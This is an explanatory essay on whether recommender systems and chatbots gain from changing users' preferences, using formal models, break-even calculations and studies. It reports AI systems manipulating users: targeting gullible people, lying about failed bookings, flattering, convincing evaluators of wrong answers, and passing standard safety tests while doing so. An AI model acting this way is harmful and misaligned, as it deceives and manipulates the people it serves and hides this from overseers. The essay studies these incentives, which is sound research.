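An average can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose a feed shifted the tastes of 2 percent of its users by a full standard deviation and didn't change anyone else's. The average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 78,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The near-zero averages in the large feed experiments therefore don't rule out strong effects on a small minority.

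Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did not help much in the advice setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it made the model look better on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead, which would be harder to catch.

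These results concern pleasing people more than changing them. Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the simulated users had no lasting tastes that the model could reshape. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The susceptible users may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had asked for background details that implied gullibility. However, the result held when the researchers made these clues less direct.

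### From written rules to real people

The table sorts these studies by whom the system influenced, from users who follow written rules to real people.

| Study | Whom the system influenced | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Curmei and colleagues | Users with hand-written rules | Nothing, since the researchers wrote the strategy |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Users with hand-written rules | Clicks |
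| Krueger and colleagues (news site) | Users with hand-written rules | Accurate predictions of clicks |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users with hand-written rules, in some tests through a model learned from their choices | Engagement |
| Williams and colleagues | Users played by a language model | Users' ratings |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Real people, through a model learned from other people's choices | Steering people |

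The simulations show that a system rewarded for an ordinary score can learn to influence its users. The games show that a system can steer real people when it is rewarded for influencing them. None of the six studies tested a system rewarded for an ordinary score on real people.

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval made a language model better at convincing real evaluators that its wrong answers were right. This is a change in what the evaluators believed.

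Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Training on users' ratings therefore probably helped produce behaviour the company had not intended. But most people already like praise, so the model could raise its ratings without changing what anyone wanted.

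## When does it pay a system to change people's preferences?

Flattery raises a model's ratings immediately, because most people already like it. Changing what people like usually lowers a system's score at first. If a music app plays bossa nova to a pop fan, she will skip songs for a while. The app benefits overall only if her new taste later adds more listening than the skipping lost.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

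Engineers often describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function normally stays fixed, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let it change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their dynamic-reward version, the scores come from a person, who has a different reward function in each "cognitive state". The system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a person's reward function can change just because they have learned something.

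In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to disliking them. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals are as follows.

| Steps the system looks ahead | Doing nothing | Conspiracy theories every time |
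|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

The options score equally over a horizon of two steps. Over any longer horizon, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a believer and keeping him one, even though he would have objected to this at the start.

### When an incentive must appear

To say that a system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with a policy of always doing nothing. They say that an influence incentive exists if

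*P*(sequence of cognitive states | best policy) ≠ *P*(sequence of cognitive states | doing nothing)

for every policy that earns the highest possible score. With a two-step horizon, doing nothing is one of the best policies for Bob, so there is no influence incentive. With three steps there is.

The comparison with doing nothing is harder for a feed, which always has to show something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, but admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

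Their Theorem 1 says that a system scored by the person's ratings at each moment will have an influence incentive, once its horizon is long enough, under these conditions:

- The model is finite, and every action has a certain result.
- The person starts with one reward function and can switch to only one other.
- The switch requires a particular action in a state the system can reach, and it is permanent.
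- After the switch, the system can earn a higher average score per step than it ever could without it.

The proof relies on the loss from the switch being fixed while the gain grows with every step. Suppose changing a listener's taste loses an app 10 songs at first and then gains it a tenth of a song per day. The app breaks even after 100 days. If the change loses it 1,000 songs, it breaks even after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The theorem applies in both cases, but an app that looks only a month ahead has no incentive to make the change in either.

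The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, so its conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an incentive. It probably doesn't cover most real tastes either, since induced changes tend to fade.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows what fading does. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose changing someone's taste costs *c* once and gains *g* on the first day, and a fraction *λ* of the gain survives from each day to the next. Over a horizon of *H* days, the change pays if

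*g*(1 − *λ*^*H*)/(1 − *λ*) > *c*

Suppose the change loses the app 10 songs that the listener would otherwise have played, and gains it one extra song on the first day.

| Half-life of the shift | Songs gained in 30 days | Day the app breaks even | Most it could ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.8 | Never | 4.8 |
| 7 days | 10.1 | 29 | 10.6 |
| 60 days | 25.5 | 11 | 87 |

If a preference shift has a half-life of three days, no horizon is long enough to make it worthwhile for the system, because the total gain from a fading shift cannot exceed *g*/(1 − *λ*). Under Theorem 1's permanent switch, the total gain can grow without limit.

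But an app need not leave the shift alone. Suppose it renews the shift every day after the first, at a cost of *u* songs a day, so that the listener's new taste stays at full strength. The net gain is then

*gH* − *c* − *u*(*H* − 1)

The half-life has dropped out of the formula.

| What the app does | Half-life | Net gain over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shift alone | 3 days | −5.2 |
| Leaves the shift alone | 60 days | 15.5 |
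| Renews it for 0.1 songs a day | Any | 17.1 |
| Renews it for 0.5 songs a day | Any | 5.5 |
| Renews it for 0.9 songs a day | Any | −6.1 |

A shift that would halve in three days can be worth more than one that lasts for months, provided it needs little upkeep. Durability still matters if it affects how much upkeep the shift needs. For example, if replacing a tenth of the shift takes a tenth of *c*, upkeep comes to about 2 songs a day for the three-day shift and 0.1 for the sixty-day one.

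A feed, though, may need no extra effort to maintain a taste it has changed. Once the listener likes bossa nova, the songs that maintain her taste are also the songs she wants to hear. In the extreme case, Bob's new taste disappears as soon as the system stops, yet changing him is worthwhile from the third step because each conspiracy theory that keeps him a believer also earns 100 points.

### What the measured effects can tell us

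Researchers have measured how fast some shifts in preferences fade, but they have rarely measured how much a shift costs or earns a company. If we know only a shift's half-life, we can still use the rule to calculate the most a company could spend on causing it without losing money, as a multiple of the first day's gain.

| Influence | Estimated half-life | Highest cost that pays over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
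| A presidential campaign advertisement | About 4 days | 6 times the first day's gain |
| A political conversation with GPT-4o | 20 to 24 days | 19 to 20 times |
| A conversation about social media | About 29 days | 22 times |

The last row comes from a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their eight-week test of hidden arguments. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The half-life is a rough estimate because the true remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18.

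The main experiment suggests that it is difficult for a chatbot to maintain a change in people's preferences. Over eight weeks, people had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned a basic income if their chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against it, or about one reminder every three to four weeks. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

Raising the subject more often could drive people away. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which would have been obvious to users. In the experiment, even subtle arguments made participants slightly less inclined to keep using the chatbot. A feed can raise a subject more easily, because it can show someone posts about it every day without changing the topic of a conversation.

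When a system needs only one decision from a person, a change in what that person wants doesn't have to last. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence but had no detectable effect on later giving. If the conversation cost less than 21 pence, it paid for itself immediately.

### A few people, or a great many

Changing people's preferences can benefit a system even when the average effect is too small to justify trying it on everyone. Suppose each attempt lowers the system's score by 10 points but raises it by 100 if the person is susceptible, and only 2 percent of people are. Trying it on everyone gains an average of 2 points per person, for a net loss of 8. Trying it only on susceptible people produces a net gain of 90 points per person.

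The system doesn't have to identify susceptible people perfectly, either, because it comes out ahead with any group in which more than one person in ten is susceptible. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to single out such a minority. In the same study, models trained this way often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests might not notice.

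Small shifts in preferences can also pay if they reach enough people. Suppose a company spends £1 million on a new ranking method that slightly changes users' tastes, and the change brings in 5 pence per user. With a million users the company loses £950,000, and with 100 million it makes a profit of £4 million.

A small effect on a large population could similarly be important in a vote. Velez and colleagues estimated that hidden arguments would move a ballot on basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, or 100,000 votes among ten million voters who used the chatbot. But their margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points (160,000 votes) to a gain of 3.7 points (370,000 votes), so this experiment cannot show whether the effect on votes exists.

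### Does it pay to make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that a feed gains by changing people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He added that people with extreme views and tastes are probably easier to predict, so we should expect feeds to polarise their users even though the algorithms are politically neutral.

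Suppose the listener wants pop on half of all days and bossa nova on the rest, and the app can't predict which she will want on a given day. It will be right half the time whichever it plays. If she came to want pop on nine days in ten, the app could play pop every day and be right 90 percent of the time.

For an app scored on clicks, though, predictability helps only if it comes with more clicking. Someone who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable but gives the app no clicks. Moderate tastes can also be predictable, as with a person who reads the same moderate newspaper every morning. Russell presents the link between extreme tastes and predictability as common sense, not as a measured result.

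Russell says that "theoretical analysis and simulations" support his account, and cites Carroll's 2022 simulations, which he co-authored. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes that work as showing that certain recommender systems try to manipulate people, but the people were simulated. Russell acknowledges that the hypothesis needs large-scale tests and blames the platforms' secrecy for the lack of them. The big Facebook and Instagram experiments published the same year do not test it, because they measured political attitudes, not whether people's clicks became easier to predict.

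zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on a discussion forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. People are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable should be lost in random noise. It should also be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. And if a system introduces someone to a new channel and she watches more of it, she may only have learned that the channel exists.

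Noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform, which has far more users than the about 27,000 needed to detect even a very small average shift. But the system would still have to connect a click today with a recommendation from weeks ago, which is harder than detecting a change in the average.

The point about existing tastes is stronger. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarising users hardly raised clicks, and the gain would probably be smaller with real people, whose tastes move less easily. But the simulated system learned to polarise users anyway, so a small gain doesn't guarantee that a system will leave people's tastes alone.

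### Change that nobody gains from

A feed could also change people's tastes without gaining anything from the change. In the replies to zdgroff, the commenter reallyeli suggests that people click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, which makes them more extreme. The system would choose the same content even if people's views never changed.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this side effect would still count as an influence incentive if every highest-scoring policy had it. They chose a broad definition because accidental influence can do as much harm as influence that raises the system's score. An earlier definition by Tom Everitt and colleagues is narrower. Roughly, it counts an incentive only if the system could score differently if it could set the person's preferences directly.

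To tell the two explanations apart, reallyeli proposes giving an algorithm a choice between content that many people will click and content that fewer will click but that will polarise those who do. An algorithm that only follows clicks would choose the first, while one that benefits from changing people might choose the second, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system did. No one seems to have run this test on a commercial feed.

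The right remedy depends on why people's preferences are changing. If a system is giving up clicks now to change people in ways that earn more clicks later, reducing the weight it gives to future clicks may help. That won't help if people are drifting because of what they already click on. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer removing the incentive, because a system rewarded for preserving preferences might also prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

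### Why a short horizon is not enough

Shortening a system's horizon doesn't always protect people, even though Bob was safe from a system that looked only one or two steps ahead. Suppose a reader clicks on 8 ordinary news stories a day. A day of clickbait gets 10 clicks, but leaves her so disillusioned that she clicks on only 5 stories a day afterwards. A system that looked only one day ahead would choose the clickbait. Clickbait mostly changes her trust in the site, but that changes how she rates everything on it.

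A system that plans one day ahead chooses clickbait, because 10 is more than 8. If it plans two days ahead, it shows her news today, because news today and clickbait tomorrow gives a total of 18, while clickbait today gives 15. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it keeps putting the clickbait off and never shows it. But if its task has a fixed last day, it will show her clickbait then, because her trust afterwards doesn't affect its total.

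Companies have already explored longer horizons. YouTube did so partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues. A commenter in zdgroff's thread also points to a paper in which Facebook experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, using a method that can plan ahead.

A system that looks only 10 steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes 20 steps, and building up a compulsive habit may take longer than tricking someone into a click. A company that extends the system's horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore end up encouraging compulsive use.

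As the horizon lengthens, the better choice can switch from doing nothing to influencing someone, and then back. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing someone loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward per step eventually falling below zero. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
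|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Changing people's preferences benefits the system only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A company that tested horizons of 5 and 16 would find no problem at either and might wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe.

A short horizon may also hide an incentive without removing it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if changing people would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it wouldn't. A change to the training method can "reveal" the incentive, as happened when they kept copying their best-scoring short-sighted learners. The system may still not "pursue" a revealed incentive, perhaps because it lacks the data to work out how. So a system that isn't changing its users today might start after a routine update.

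### Whose ratings should count?

Bob's case depends on having him rate each step by his preferences at that moment. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. A company could instead use Bob's ratings from the beginning or the end.

Scoring the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out believing them, the system will keep him believing and will draw him back if he stops. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

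A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also benefit from changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he hates it and rates every step at −10. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write and keep him writing, however miserable he becomes.

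Scoring a system by people's final preferences gives it the most freedom, because it can change the person who will judge it. Even if it plans only one step ahead, it scores higher by turning Bob into a believer, since the new Bob approves of what it just did. The usual way to train chatbots on human feedback is somewhat similar. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by persuading or flattering them.

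| Ratings that count | What scores best with Bob | What scores best with the would-be poet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaving him alone, unless he starts as a believer | Encouraging him to write |
| Current | Making him a believer, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Leaving him alone |
| Final | Making him a believer | Encouraging him until the last step |

Even if the believer's ratings really are +100, we can't conclude that changing Bob is good for him overall without assuming that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. If the original Bob knew that his ratings would be added to the believer's, he could rate the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 to cancel the next ten steps. The believer could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

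Adding up current ratings can even favour influence that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate more generously, giving 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

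Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find problems with all of them. The most cautious lets a system act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories. But they also describe Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired and welcomes them once they have energised her. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so the rule also forbids the trainer from ever nudging her.
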